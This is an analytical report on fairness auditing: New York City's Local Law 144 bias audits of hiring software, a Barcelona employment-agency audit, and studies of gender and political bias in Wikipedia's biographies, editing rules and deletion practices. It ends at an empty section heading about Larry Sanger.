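Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit under New York City's Local Law 144 would have declared the Barcelona system non-discriminatory. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it mainly requires employers to have an independent auditor test the software every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

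The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates a disparate impact ratio, which the rule calls an "impact ratio", by dividing the share of each group's applicants who move forward by the share in the most successful group. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The rule requires these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The rule does not require results by age, salary or working hours.

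A New York audit would therefore not have had to report the gaps in mid-salary and full-time jobs, the pay gap within sectors, the low ratio for women aged 46 to 55 or the absence of older people. Galdón-Clavell is right about that, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not require an audit to pass or fail anyone.

Her comparison also uses the wrong outcome, because it assumes that a New York auditor would compare registered candidates with those hired. The New York rule covers who moves forward after an employer uses the software, including who is selected for an interview, so the nearest equivalent in Barcelona is the shortlist. The audit gives no single ratio for all shortlisting, but its yearly figures allow a rough estimate. In 2017, about 18% of entries led to a place on the shortlist, and the rate for men was about 6.5 percentage points higher than for women. If roughly half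 the entries were women's, the rates were about 21% and 15%, a ratio of about 0.70. By 2022, the overall rate had fallen to about 9% and the gap to 1.3 points, for a ratio of about 0.87. A New York audit of shortlisting would probably have shown a ratio below the warning level in 2017 but not in 2022.

Also, the law might not have required an audit. It applies only if the software uses machine learning or a similar technique to make a prediction or classification, and the employer relies on that result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Barcelona Activa's analysts read the profiles themselves, and TalentClue may do little more than search for keywords.

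If the law did apply, the auditor would still have to decide what to test. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules don't specify whether an audit covers the software alone, the whole decision process or part of it. To test only TalentClue's search, the auditor would need to know whom it excluded, and the agency has no record of that.

### What employers in New York published

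Few employers have published audits, and it is hard to tell why. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Galdón-Clavell cites this as evidence that only 5% of covered employers published an audit, but nobody knows how many of the 391 the law covered, because employers largely decide that for themselves. An employer without a published report may have broken the law, use no such software or believe that its software falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

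The published reports looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Wright and colleagues could not determine whether the software was that even-handed or whether employers had withheld bad results. The second explanation has some support. Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, said that clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. Employers have a reason to do this, because a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case, while the city's fines are comparatively small. The study drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits.

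The results were less favourable in a larger collection, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), which gathered 116 audits from 44 reports published by early November 2024. In that collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80. One audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and needs only one low ratio to count, so this conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so the required breakdowns can reveal gaps that comparing men and women as a whole would miss. Breakdowns by age or pay would plausibly reveal more.

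In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was under examination, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. If they were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%. Both figures are worst cases for the applicants' results, not estimates of how many ratios were actually low.

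The law allows companies that use the same hiring software to pool their data, so a report on one employer's website may reflect mostly other employers' applicants. The median score is a bad substitute for the score an employer requires. If a company interviews only the top 10% of applicants, the share of each group scoring in the top half is a poor guide to who gets an interview. Some auditors used invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Gerchick and colleagues recommend auditing the full hiring process, including how the software interacts with human decision-makers.

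In December 2025, New York's state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective, as DLA Piper reported. Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the DCWP as more aggressive under a new commissioner, though it covers the agency's work in general. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more reports, but it would not change what auditors have to measure.

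### The case for continuous monitoring

In Barcelona, the gap in shortlisting was large in 2017 and small in 2022, although the audit found no record of a retrained model or a deliberate attempt to reduce the gap. An audit of either year alone would have missed this change. Galdón-Clavell concludes that periodic audits are not enough and that agencies should also monitor fairness continuously. They would track selected measures for each group and stage while the system is in use, and investigate when a gap passed a set level. Independent audits would continue and could use these records.

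How much fairer the process became depends on the measure. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. But shortlisting rates fell by half for everyone, probably because more people competed for each vacancy, and that alone would have cut the gap to about 3.25 points without changing women's chances relative to men's. Women's relative chances did improve, for unknown reasons, but by less than the fall in percentage points suggests.

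These results are good evidence against relying on a single audit but weaker evidence for continuous monitoring. Galdón-Clavell used yearly figures, so yearly audits, which New York already requires, would have shown the same trend. To show that monitoring needs to be more frequent, she would need an example of a harmful change that appeared and disappeared between yearly audits, or one that did a lot of damage before the next audit. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An agency that tested 20 sectors every month at the usual 5% significance level would get about one a month by chance.

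She also has a commercial interest in the question because she works for Eticas.ai, which sells software for measuring bias. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes the firm's product for complying with Local Law 144 as a "lite" version of its main auditing platform. The firm has long argued for broader audits. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) objected that an employer counts as fair under New York's ratio if it hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. Both rates are 50%, but the ratio doesn't show why only two women applied. The objection is sound, and an EU research project funded the Barcelona audit. Still, independent researchers should check the case for broader audits, since Eticas.ai could sell them.

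Monitoring would also miss anything the agency does not record. Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies document search terms, use standard names for occupations and record how analysts intervene. She also recommends that analysts be able to question an employer's requirements before starting a search, and that public agencies buy only software whose vendors provide enough information for an independent assessment. The audit reports no trial of these changes. Recording each search, including the filters and the profiles it left out, would be a sensible start. A later auditor could then find out whether women are left out of TalentClue's results or passed over when the analyst chooses among them.

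## Does Wikipedia add gender bias of its own, or only reflect society's?

The Barcelona records did not show who deserved a place on a shortlist, so nobody could check whether equally deserving women and men had equal chances. Researchers face the same difficulty with Wikipedia. About a fifth of its biographies are of women, but women have had fewer chances to become famous. According to research reviewed in *Survival of the Notable* (2024), women account for 5% to 10% of the biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries. Much of that imbalance must be older than Wikipedia. To find out what Wikipedia adds, researchers have to compare equally notable women and men. Their results differ widely, partly because they measure notability in different ways.

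### Wikipedia as a decision system

*Fairness in Socio-Technical Systems* (Damadi and Davoust, 2023) related the biases described in 75 papers on Wikipedia to fairness standards designed for algorithms. Damadi's thesis treats the whole encyclopedia as if it were a single classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories). A notable person without a biography then counts as an error, and an auditor can compare the error rates for women and men.

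The result of the equal opportunity test depends on who counts as truly notable. In the invented table in the first section, 75% of deserving women (30 of 40) and 75% of deserving men had an article. Suppose that under a better standard, 20 more of the women counted as deserving, three of whom already had articles. Then only 55% of deserving women (33 of 60) would have one, compared with 75% of deserving men, and Wikipedia would fail the test even though no article had changed.

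In *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016), Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues cite their earlier finding that women and men on three lists of notable people were equally likely to be in Wikipedia. Studies that measured notability by academic citations found that women were less likely to be included. Wagner and colleagues also explain how a list can mislead. If its compilers demanded more of women than of men, the women on it will be more accomplished than the men, and equal coverage would mean that Wikipedia also holds women to a higher standard.

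Some outcomes have no standard to judge them by. Wikipedia's rules determine whether an editor should have reverted a change, but no rule specifies how many other biographies should link to a person's. Damadi concludes that demographic parity is the only one of these measures an auditor can use in such cases. It can reveal a difference but not whether the difference is deserved. For example, Wagner and colleagues ranked biographies with PageRank, which scores a page highly if many important pages link to it. Women had 16.8% of the biographies of people born since 1900 but a smaller share of the top-ranked ones, whatever cutoff the researchers used. Editors may have neglected to link to women's biographies, or the women may have had less influence on the other people in the encyclopedia.

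### Who has a biography?

The most direct method is to take a list of notable people and look each of them up. Reagle and Rhue (2011) did this in *Gender Bias in Wikipedia and Britannica* with about 21,000 names, most of them from a biographical dictionary. Wikipedia lacked articles on 13% of the women and 5% of the men, while the online Encyclopædia Britannica lacked articles on 49% of the women and 33% of the men. Women were therefore 2.6 times as likely as men to be missing from Wikipedia and 1.5 times as likely to be missing from Britannica.

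The figure of 2.6 is somewhat too high because it comes from dividing rounded percentages. The underlying counts give about 2.3, or 2.1 without a list that contained only women. *The Nuance of the Gendergap Statistics*, by Reagle, points out that the figure is also easy to misread. It compares the shares of women and men who were missing, so it does not support Damadi's report that notable men were at least twice as likely as notable women to have a biography. Wikipedia looks worse than Britannica if one compares the shares missing, but better if one compares the shares included. It had articles on 87% of the women and 95% of the men (a ratio of 0.92), while Britannica had articles on 51% and 67% (a ratio of 0.76).

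Wagner and colleagues studied only people who already had Wikipedia biographies. They reasoned that if women face a higher bar, the women who clear it should be more notable on average than the men. They used the number of language editions in which a person appeared as a rough measure of notability. Women appeared in about 13% more editions than men of the same profession and decade of birth. The shortage of women was also greatest among people with an article in only one language. Among those in this group born since 1900, there were 5.62 men for every woman, compared with 4.94 expected by chance. The researchers call this a subtle "glass ceiling", but they could not determine whether it came from editors, from men writing about themselves or from less published coverage of women.

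Averages also don't reliably show where the bar is. Suppose the bar is 5 points for everyone, three men score 5, 5 and 8, and two women score 5 and 9. The women's average is 7 and the men's is 6, even though both faced the same bar. Women can also face a higher bar and still have a lower average.

Studying a whole profession avoids this problem because it includes people without articles. Adams, Brückner and Naslund (2019), in *Who Counts as a Notable Sociologist on Wikipedia?*, listed almost 3,000 sociologists at US research universities and found that 16% of the men and 7% of the women had a page. The women were on average more junior and less cited, so the researchers then compared men and women of similar academic rank, career length, department standing and H-index. (An H-index of 10 means that a scholar has 10 publications with at least 10 citations each.) Women's odds of having a page,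 meaning the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one, were then 0.75 times men's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.99. The result is barely statistically significant, and the true gap could be large or tiny.

Adams and colleagues found that men were at least twice as likely as women to have a biography before adjusting for notability. Damadi cites this figure as if it compared equally notable men and women, but Adams and colleagues attribute about half of the gap to differences in rank, career length and notability. They also found that, among sociologists with pages, the typical man had a higher H-index than the typical woman (27 against 22). By Wagner and colleagues' reasoning, this would suggest a lower bar for women, yet women were less likely to have a page than men with similar records.

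In *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia*, Venus (2024) used more detailed data, following more than 32,000 economists from 2001 to 2019 and accounting for their publications, citations, prizes, fellowships and editorial posts. Women were 53% less likely than men to have an entry, but only about 9% less likely than men with similar records. This remaining gap came from unwritten articles, not deletions, and it closed over time. In the 2000s, editors chose too many men relative to their achievements. Since 2011, editors outside the campaigns for gender equality have chosen women and men evenly, while those in the campaigns have favoured women. The result may not hold for other disciplines. *Female scholars need to achieve more for equal public recognition* (2019) covered three fields and found women less likely to be on Wikipedia at every level of scientific success.

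### State legislators

Damadi chose to study members of the 50 US state legislatures because Wikipedia's rules count anyone who holds that office as notable. He left out eight transgender and non-binary legislators, a group too small to analyse, which left 6,088 people.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 2,001 | 4,087 |
| With a biography | 1,774 (88.7%) | 3,685 (90.2%) |
| Without a biography | 227 (11.3%) | 402 (9.8%) |

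Because everyone in the table deserves an article, the rate of wrongly missing biographies is the number without one divided by the total:

Women: 227 ÷ 2,001 = 11.3%

Men: 402 ÷ 4,087 = 9.8%

The disparate impact ratio is 88.7 ÷ 90.2 = 0.98, far above the warning level of 0.80. If women had articles at the same rate as men, about 30 more women would have one. Demographic parity and equal opportunity give the same result here because all the legislators deserve an article. Equalized odds also requires comparing people who don't deserve one, and there are none in this group.

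Damadi's significance test gives a *p*-value of 0.077, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if women and men had equal chances. That is above the usual 5% threshold, but it does not prove that the chances were equal. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the same counts runs from 0.2 percentage points in women's favour to 3.2 points against them, which is consistent with a small bias but not a large one. The articles were also similar in length, with women's about 3% shorter on average.

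Women made up 32.9% of the legislators and 32.5% of those with Wikipedia biographies, so the gender gap in these biographies mainly reflects who holds office.

The next table compares the studies on one measure, women's chance of having an article divided by men's. It excludes Wagner and colleagues' study because they did not count people without articles.

| Study | People compared | All women and men | Similarly notable women and men |
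|---|---|---|---|
| Reagle and Rhue | People on lists of notable figures | Not measured | 0.92 |
| Adams and colleagues | US sociologists | 0.44 | 0.75 (ratio of odds) |
| Venus | Economists | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Damadi | US state legislators | Not measured | 0.98 |

*The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, states that women are systematically less likely than similarly notable white men to have articles. This reasonably summarizes the evidence on sociologists, but it is too broad for legislators or for economists in recent years. Wikipedia has added some bias of its own in some fields and periods. Among both sociologists and economists, much of the raw gap comes from differences in career and recorded achievement that existed outside Wikipedia.

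Damadi suggests that legislators did so much better than sociologists because a clear test of notability leaves less room for bias, and that there may also be institutional support for giving every elected representative a biography. An editor can quickly check whether someone sits in a state senate, but has to judge whether a sociologist has had a significant impact on the field. Wagner and colleagues likewise expect bias to appear in doubtful cases, where editors must rely on their own judgement. This fits with *“Too Soon” to Count?*, a study of deletion debates in which Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi found that editors apply notability tests to academics unevenly by race and gender.

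The explanation is plausible but untested, because the two groups differ in other ways. About 90% of the legislators had articles, compared with 12% of the sociologists. When nearly everyone is covered, volunteers' preferences about whom to cover matter little. A legislature also publishes a full list of its members, so missing articles are easy to spot. A better test would compare coverage of a single profession before and after Wikipedia adopted a clear rule for it.

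### How do biographies describe women and men?

Even when Wikipedia has an article about a woman, it may describe her differently from a man. Wagner and colleagues found that words about family, relationships and gender were more typical of the opening sections of women's biographies, although the difference was statistically significant only for people born before 1900. They also looked at adjectives, on the theory that people describe their own group's successes in general terms ("a brilliant player") and outsiders' successes as single events ("she won the match"). Adjectives were almost 9% more likely to express positive points in men's biographies, and 1.6% more likely to express negative points in women's. The researchers describe the effects as very small.

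Damadi measured the overall difference between women's and men's biographies instead of searching for particular words. A language model converted each biography into 96 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier used them to predict whether the subject was a man or a woman. If women's and men's biographies were interchangeable, the classifier could do no better than guess. It was right 90% of the time for 51,116 randomly chosen biographies and 68% of the time for the legislators. A human reader was right 69% of the time on 75 of the legislators' biographies, with names and gendered words removed.

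Damadi concludes that much of the general difference disappears among people with the same job. In a random sample, the classifier can learn that footballers are usually men, but among legislators it has to rely on smaller differences.

The two accuracy figures are not fully comparable. Damadi removed words such as "she" and "husband" only from the legislators' biographies, which lowered accuracy by two or three points. He also treats 50% as the accuracy of guessing, but does not state whether the test contained equal numbers of women and men. If the test contained all the legislators' biographies, 67.5% of which are about men, a program that always answered "man" would have scored almost as well as the classifier. The same program would score about 80% on a random sample of Wikipedia's biographies.

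A second experiment avoids this problem. Damadi took 522 biographies of women and 522 of men, averaged the numbers for each group and measured the distance between the two averages. It was 0.22 for the legislators, compared with 0.32 for people of all professions. He then shuffled the legislators' biographies into two random groups 100,000 times, and the distance reached 0.22 only 173 times. The biographies of female and male legislators therefore differ, though less than those of women and men in general.

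Neither experiment can show whether the difference comes from biased writing. The cues that revealed legislators' gender included military service and volunteer firefighting for men, and children's books and work as a nanny for women. These are presumably facts about their lives, but an accurate biography can still be biased if editors mention a woman's job as a nanny and leave out a man's. To detect that, a researcher would need an independent record of each life to compare with the article. Spouses pose the same problem. "Husband" was more prominent in female politicians' biographies than "wife" was in men's, but Damadi points out that a powerful woman's husband may be better known than a powerful man's wife. For example, editors have good reason to discuss Barack Obama at length in an article about Michelle Obama.

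### Matching people with similar lives

A stricter method is to compare each woman with a man whose life was as similar as possible. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2021) did this using the categories that editors attach to articles. For each woman, a program searched for the man whose categories were most similar, giving much more weight to rare categories such as "American short story writers" than to common ones such as "Living people". The program dropped pairs with fewer than two categories in common, which left 64,828 pairs of living people.

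Without matching, the words most typical of men's articles included "League" and "club", because so many of the men were athletes. With matching, the sports terms at the top of the list gave way to words such as "himself" and "wife". But the articles still differed:

| Average per article | Women | Matched men |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 669 | 792 |
| Edits | 126 | 147 |
| Language editions | 5.4 | 6.1 |
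| Age in months | 111 | 129 |

The women's articles were 16% shorter and had received fewer edits, but they were also a year and a half younger. Both groups averaged about 1.14 edits a month over their lifetimes, so the women's articles may have fewer edits because they were started later, not because editors neglect them. The later start could itself be a sign of bias, since it means volunteers wrote about the men first.

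Wagner and colleagues found the opposite pattern in language editions, with women appearing in more of them than comparable men. Field and colleagues used a different sample, which excluded dead people and very short articles, and they matched people on far more than profession and date of birth. Because the finding reverses with the choice of sample, it is weak evidence of a glass ceiling across the whole encyclopedia.

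Matching rules out some explanations but not all of them. Two novelists may share every category even though one has won more prizes or received more reviews. Editors assign the categories, so any bias in their choices would also affect the matches. Field and colleagues accept that they cannot always separate editors' bias from inequality in society, and recommend using their results to find articles that deserve a closer look.

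Comparing articles about the same people in two languages partly avoids the problem. In 912 pairs, articles about African Americans averaged 660 words in Spanish, compared with 824 for their matches. In English, the same people's articles showed no significant difference. The subjects' lives are the same in both languages, so they alone cannot explain the Spanish gap. Spanish-language newspapers and books might explain it if they cover African Americans less fully. Researchers could use the same comparison for gender.

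### Is the notability standard itself fair?

Comparisons of "similarly notable" people all rely on some existing measure of notability. If that measure undervalues women, a study can find equal treatment where a fairer measure would show bias. Adams and colleagues make this criticism of their own method. Wikipedia's test for academics gives weight to membership of prestigious societies, some of which elect mostly white men. Research also suggests that women receive fewer citations partly because they are women. Suppose a man's paper receives 20 citations and an equally good paper by a woman receives 15. Adjusting for citations will make part of her lower chance of having a Wikipedia article look justified. Adams and colleagues therefore regard their estimate of the gap as conservative.

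A 2018 essay in boundary 2, a journal of literature and culture, extends the criticism to history. It argues that people treated women as unworthy of consideration for most of recorded time. A rule that requires published sources carries those judgements into the present. Applying such a rule identically to everyone would satisfy equalized odds, as Damadi notes, but not necessarily demographic parity.

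There is a serious case for leaving the standard alone. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia arguably cannot be responsible for eliminating inequalities that it merely mirrors, and that trying might conflict with its neutrality policy. An encyclopedia that gave equal space to female and male generals of the 18th century would misinform readers about who commanded armies. This argument is strongest where women were kept out of a role altogether and weaker where they did the work but others failed to record it, because the encyclopedia is then already misinforming readers.

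Wagner and colleagues suggest relaxing the notability guidelines for women who are locally important but hard to document. This would bring in some women who were overlooked in the sources, but it would also mean judging women and men by different rules and accepting articles that other editors would find harder to check. Wikipedia could avoid the double standard by accepting a wider range of evidence for everyone, though women might not benefit more than men.

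Clearer rules would not produce equal numbers of biographies of men and women either. The rule for state legislators leaves editors little room to favour men, and it produced almost equal rates of coverage for male and female legislators. Men still have 67.5% of the resulting biographies because they hold about two-thirds of the seats.

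## Which Wikipedia rules and editing practices produce unequal coverage?

Wikipedia's rules give every state legislator a claim to a biography, but no equally clear rule covers most people. Whether they get an article depends on which subjects interest volunteers, what publishers have printed, and how other editors receive a new page.

### Who edits

Surveys consistently find far more men than women among Wikipedia's editors, but the exact share is uncertain. *Templates and sovereignty* (Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 report in which 87% of editors were men. Such surveys are voluntary, and women and men may respond at different rates. Wikipedia's page *Wikipedians/Demographics* cites a study that measured this effect and estimated that men made up 84% of the English edition's editors in 2008. In a 2011 survey of all language editions, 91% of respondents were men.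 The more recent figure from Baker and Al Sawadi, 14.2% women, covers only the most active editors of each article. Because these figures cover different groups, they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

The Wikimedia Foundation wanted women to make up 25% of editors by 2015, but Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales admitted in 2014 that the foundation had completely failed (Ford and Wajcman, 2017, *‘Anyone can edit’, not everyone does*).

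Editors are also concentrated in rich countries. In 2011, 20% lived in the United States, 12% in Germany and 7% in Russia. India, with about 17% of the world's people, had 3% of editors and was the only country in the top ten outside Europe and North America.

Who edits Wikipedia can affect what it covers. Ford and Wajcman cite a journalist's comparison of two Wikipedia lists. Nearly 300 editors had made 600 edits to the list of female poets, while more than 1,000 editors had made over 2,500 edits to the newer list of pornographic actresses. The list of actresses was carefully referenced, while the list of poets was a mess. This is only one pair of lists, and a list with more readers will attract more editors whatever their gender.

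However, a mostly male group of editors does not always neglect women. Venus found that editors outside the campaigns for gender equality have chosen female and male economists evenly since 2011. The lack of female editors is a plausible cause of gaps in coverage, but its effect probably varies by subject and period.

### Gaps in the press carry over

Editors applying the notability rule usually want coverage in more than one publication, which can widen the relative gap between men's and women's press coverage. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have equally distinguished careers, and two newspapers each independently profile 50% of the men and 40% of the women. On average, 25 men and 16 women would be profiled in both papers, so women would have 64% as many qualifying subjects as men, compared with 80% if one profile were enough.

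| What the rule requires | Women who qualify | Men who qualify | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profile in at least one newspaper | 64 | 75 | 0.85 |
| A profile in both newspapers | 16 | 25 | 0.64 |

The newspapers' own ratio is 0.80. The stricter rule widens the gap and the looser rule narrows it, although neither mentions gender. Real newspapers often copy one another, and if both newspapers always profiled the same people, the ratio would be 0.80 under either rule.

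The rule also affects people whose societies keep much of their knowledge in spoken form. Jankowski and colleagues cite research on editors who met resistance when they tried to get Wikipedia to accept evidence from oral cultures. More newspaper coverage would not remove this obstacle, because it comes from which kinds of evidence Wikipedia accepts.

Editors also rank the publications themselves. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports Wales's example that a peer-reviewed medical paper carries more weight than a claim in a tabloid. Editors debate the reliability of outlets on a public noticeboard and can rate one as generally unreliable. This keeps out a good deal of rumour, but a decision about one newspaper can affect thousands of articles, including those about people whom only that newspaper covered.

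Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for about 25 years, defends its rules in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*. She says a source's reliability depends on context under the guidance, and that disputes push editors to find more and better sources. She concedes that less popular articles do not get consistent attention. That matters for women with little press coverage, because the rule can help them only if someone looks for better sources.

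### Deletion

Coverage can also become unequal when editors delete existing articles. *Ms. Categorized* (2021) is by Francesca Tripodi, who also worked on the study of deletion debates in the previous section. She observed events where volunteers write about women, interviewed participants, and collected data on biographies that editors nominated for deletion between 2017 and early 2020. About a quarter of the nominated biographies were about women, compared with less than 19% of all biographies. Tripodi concluded that, among people who met the notability standard, editors more often misjudged women than men as falling short of it.

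The comparison of a quarter with 19% is weaker evidence than it looks, because editors may examine new articles more closely than old ones. Suppose an encyclopedia has 90,000 old biographies, 17% of them about women, and 10,000 new ones, 27% of them about women. Editors nominate 5% of the new biographies of each sex and none of the old ones. Women are then the subjects of 18% of all biographies but 27% of nominations, even though editors treat the sexes identically. This could be happening on Wikipedia, where the share of biographies about women has been rising, so the share among newer biographies must be higher. A fair comparison would use articles of the same age and length about women and men.

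Tripodi also looked at what happened after nomination. If a larger share of women's biographies than men's survive the debate, that suggests nominators were too quick to doubt the women's. But campaigners sometimes find new sources for women's articles during the debate, which would also raise their survival rate.

Other studies differ on how much deletion matters. Lemieux and colleagues found uneven treatment of academics, which supports Tripodi's concern, but deletions did not explain the remaining gap that Venus found among economists. Even a failed nomination for deletion takes up volunteers' time, because someone has to defend the article. If volunteers expect a dispute over each woman they add, they may write fewer biographies, and a count of deleted pages would not include the ones they never wrote.

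### Conflict and tone

Some women avoid editing because of how editors argue. Ford and Wajcman review a large survey of Wikipedia users in several countries, in which men were more confident in their knowledge than women, and the conflict involved in editing and defending text put women off. In another, in-depth study of female editors' experiences, women described avoiding certain kinds of work so they wouldn't be trolled, intimidated or harassed.

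Deletion debates and disputed articles involve the most conflict, and they are also where editors decide what stays on Wikipedia. If women avoid them, men will make more of those decisions than their share of all editors would suggest. This can affect coverage even if the number of female editors stays the same.

Ford and Wajcman object when researchers explain the survey results by saying that women lack confidence or dislike conflict, because the obvious remedy is then to change women. They think researchers should ask why an encyclopedia rewards people who enjoy arguing. The objection is reasonable, but the evidence does not distinguish between the two explanations. The women in the in-depth study had also stayed on Wikipedia, so their accounts are a poor guide to how many others left.

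Jankowski and colleagues cite research which found that editors used Wikipedia's rules on civility and neutrality to justify a culture that resists women's participation. According to Jewish Insider (2025), the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has also complained of hostility, accusing a group of editors of attacking opponents in discussions and using "Zionist" as a slur.

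### Who writes the rules

Wikipedia's policies are supposed to reflect the consensus of its editors. Jankowski and colleagues investigated how the policies gained that status by examining the edits and comments behind 15 important rules over 15 years, mainly in the English and Spanish editions, with comparisons from the Arabic, Dutch and French ones.

A rule often starts as a proposal or essay by one editor, which others begin to cite in arguments. An editor then labels it a policy or guideline by adding a template, code that displays a box at the top of the page. Newcomers then see an official rule. Jankowski and colleagues found that a very small number of editors applied these labels, and that these editors determined the consensus more than they reflected it. Editors did hold votes, polls and discussions, but never on a scale that would show what the whole community wanted.

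An early and fairly uniform group of editors wrote much of what later editors have to follow. Many of the English edition's core policies existed by the end of 2005, when it had about 600,000 registered users, compared with 46.5 million eighteen years later. The rules have changed little since. Jankowski and colleagues also cite a study of 780 rule pages in five languages, which found that revisions became rarer and smaller over time.

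Those figures exaggerate the contrast, since most registered accounts are inactive. Any editor could also have challenged a label, and some who said nothing may have agreed with it. Most importantly, a rule made by a few people does not necessarily favour men. If all the editors had voted on notability in 2005, a mostly male electorate might have chosen the same rule. The study is good evidence that a few people often made the decisions attributed to "the community". To find out how a rule affects coverage, an auditor would have to compare articles before and after its adoption.

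### Can infrastructure exclude people?

Ford and Wajcman argue that researchers who study only Wikipedia's editors miss the part of the cause that lies in its infrastructure. They use "infrastructure" to mean Wikipedia's software and tools, its policies, the laws that apply to it, and its shared ideas about what knowledge is and who counts as an expert. Newcomers have to work within all of these before they can add anything.

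Their argument depends on the idea of an installed base, the older systems on which people build a new one. Wikipedia's founders drew on the Western encyclopedia's traditional scientific idea of authority, which men had largely defined. They also adopted tools and habits from the free software movement that suit people with technical skills, in a field where men are the majority. A volunteer can therefore be at a disadvantage without meeting a hostile editor.

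Programmers of Wikipedia bots, for example, have to turn a vague idea such as vandalism into something software can detect, and a small group of volunteers approves the bots. Jankowski and colleagues point out that both steps involve human judgement, so automating enforcement does not make it neutral.

Ford and Wajcman base their case on feminist theory, earlier research and Ford's long-term observation of Wikipedia. This evidence is well suited to explaining how exclusion works, but it does not measure how many articles are missing because of the software, the policies or the culture. The same infrastructure has also produced near-equal coverage of state legislators.

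They argue that the only solution is greater diversity among those who shape the infrastructure, which partly returns to the question of who takes part. On this view, recruiting women to write biographies is not enough if men still write the code and the policies. This goal is more demanding than the Foundation's old target of 25% female participants, which applied regardless of what those participants controlled.

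### Edits that outlast their editors

Other critics complain about political bias, and much of the recent dispute concerns Israel and the Palestinians. In its March 2025 report *Editing for Hate*, the Anti-Defamation League accused about 30 editors of coordinating to emphasise criticism of Israel and play down Palestinian violence and antisemitism. According to KVIA, a US television station, the report compared them with three other groups of 30: active editors in general, editors of articles on US-China relations, and editors of the main article on the war who had not broken the rules. The accused editors were far more active than the others, but an editor can be prolific without being biased or coordinating with anyone.

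Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that rules on editors' behaviour, had already found misconduct in this area and banned eight editors from the topic in January 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that most of them held anti-Israel positions and two were pro-Israel.

The ADL's follow-up, *Damage Done* (ADL, 2026), examined what had become of the banned editors' work. Israel National News reported in *ADL* (2026) that nobody had systematically reviewed it. In *The October 7 massacre, Hamas and the Bibas family* (2026), a Hebrew report for the Israeli news site Ynet, Daniel Edelson writes that the ADL checked one banned editor's contributions to six major articles, including "Hamas", "Zionism" and "Gaza war". Of the 382 edits it could test, 346 (91%) were still in place in August 2026.

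Edelson notes that survival does not prove an edit wrong. The figure also needs to be compared with the survival rate of other editors' changes to the same pages. If 90% of those survived too, the result would be unremarkable. Editors did argue about some of the contested text, including the wording of the "Zionism" article. After that dispute, Wikipedia froze discussion of that wording for a year from February 2025.

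An edit can make information less visible without deleting it, so checking only whether the information is still on Wikipedia would miss the change. Three days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the banned editor moved most of the material on the group's antisemitism and human rights abuses from the main "Hamas" article to a separate page, "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was getting up to nearly a million views a day, while the separate page got thousands.

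The ADL also identified 19 accounts still active in the area, eight from its original group and 11 new ones. It reported that, of 229 articles edited by at least two of these accounts, the 11 new accounts had made the latest edit on about six in ten. If this means the latest edit among the 19 accounts, an even split would produce about the same share, since 11 of 19 is 58%. If it means the latest edit by anyone, the result is more notable, although that edit may be as minor as a punctuation change.

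The ADL has a stake in this dispute. In June 2024, Wikipedia's editors voted to rate it "generally unreliable" as a source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to World Religion News' *Wikipedia UnReliable Sources*. In a statement on the arbitration case, the ADL said that several leaders of the campaign against it were among the editors facing bans. In *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian campaign group that also has a stake, accuses the ADL and its allies of exposing and intimidating editors.

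When an earlier report accused Wikipedia of bias against Israel in 2024, The Signpost (2024), the editors' newspaper, argued that Wikipedia is unusually transparent because it logs every edit, discussion and administrative action in public. Wikipedia does keep these logs, and the ADL used them to trace 382 edits by one account. But the Arbitration Committee judges conduct, the Wikimedia Foundation leaves content to volunteers, and no volunteer is required to review a banned editor's past edits. This part of the ADL's complaint is well founded, whatever one thinks of the edits.

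### Larry Sanger's project and his ban

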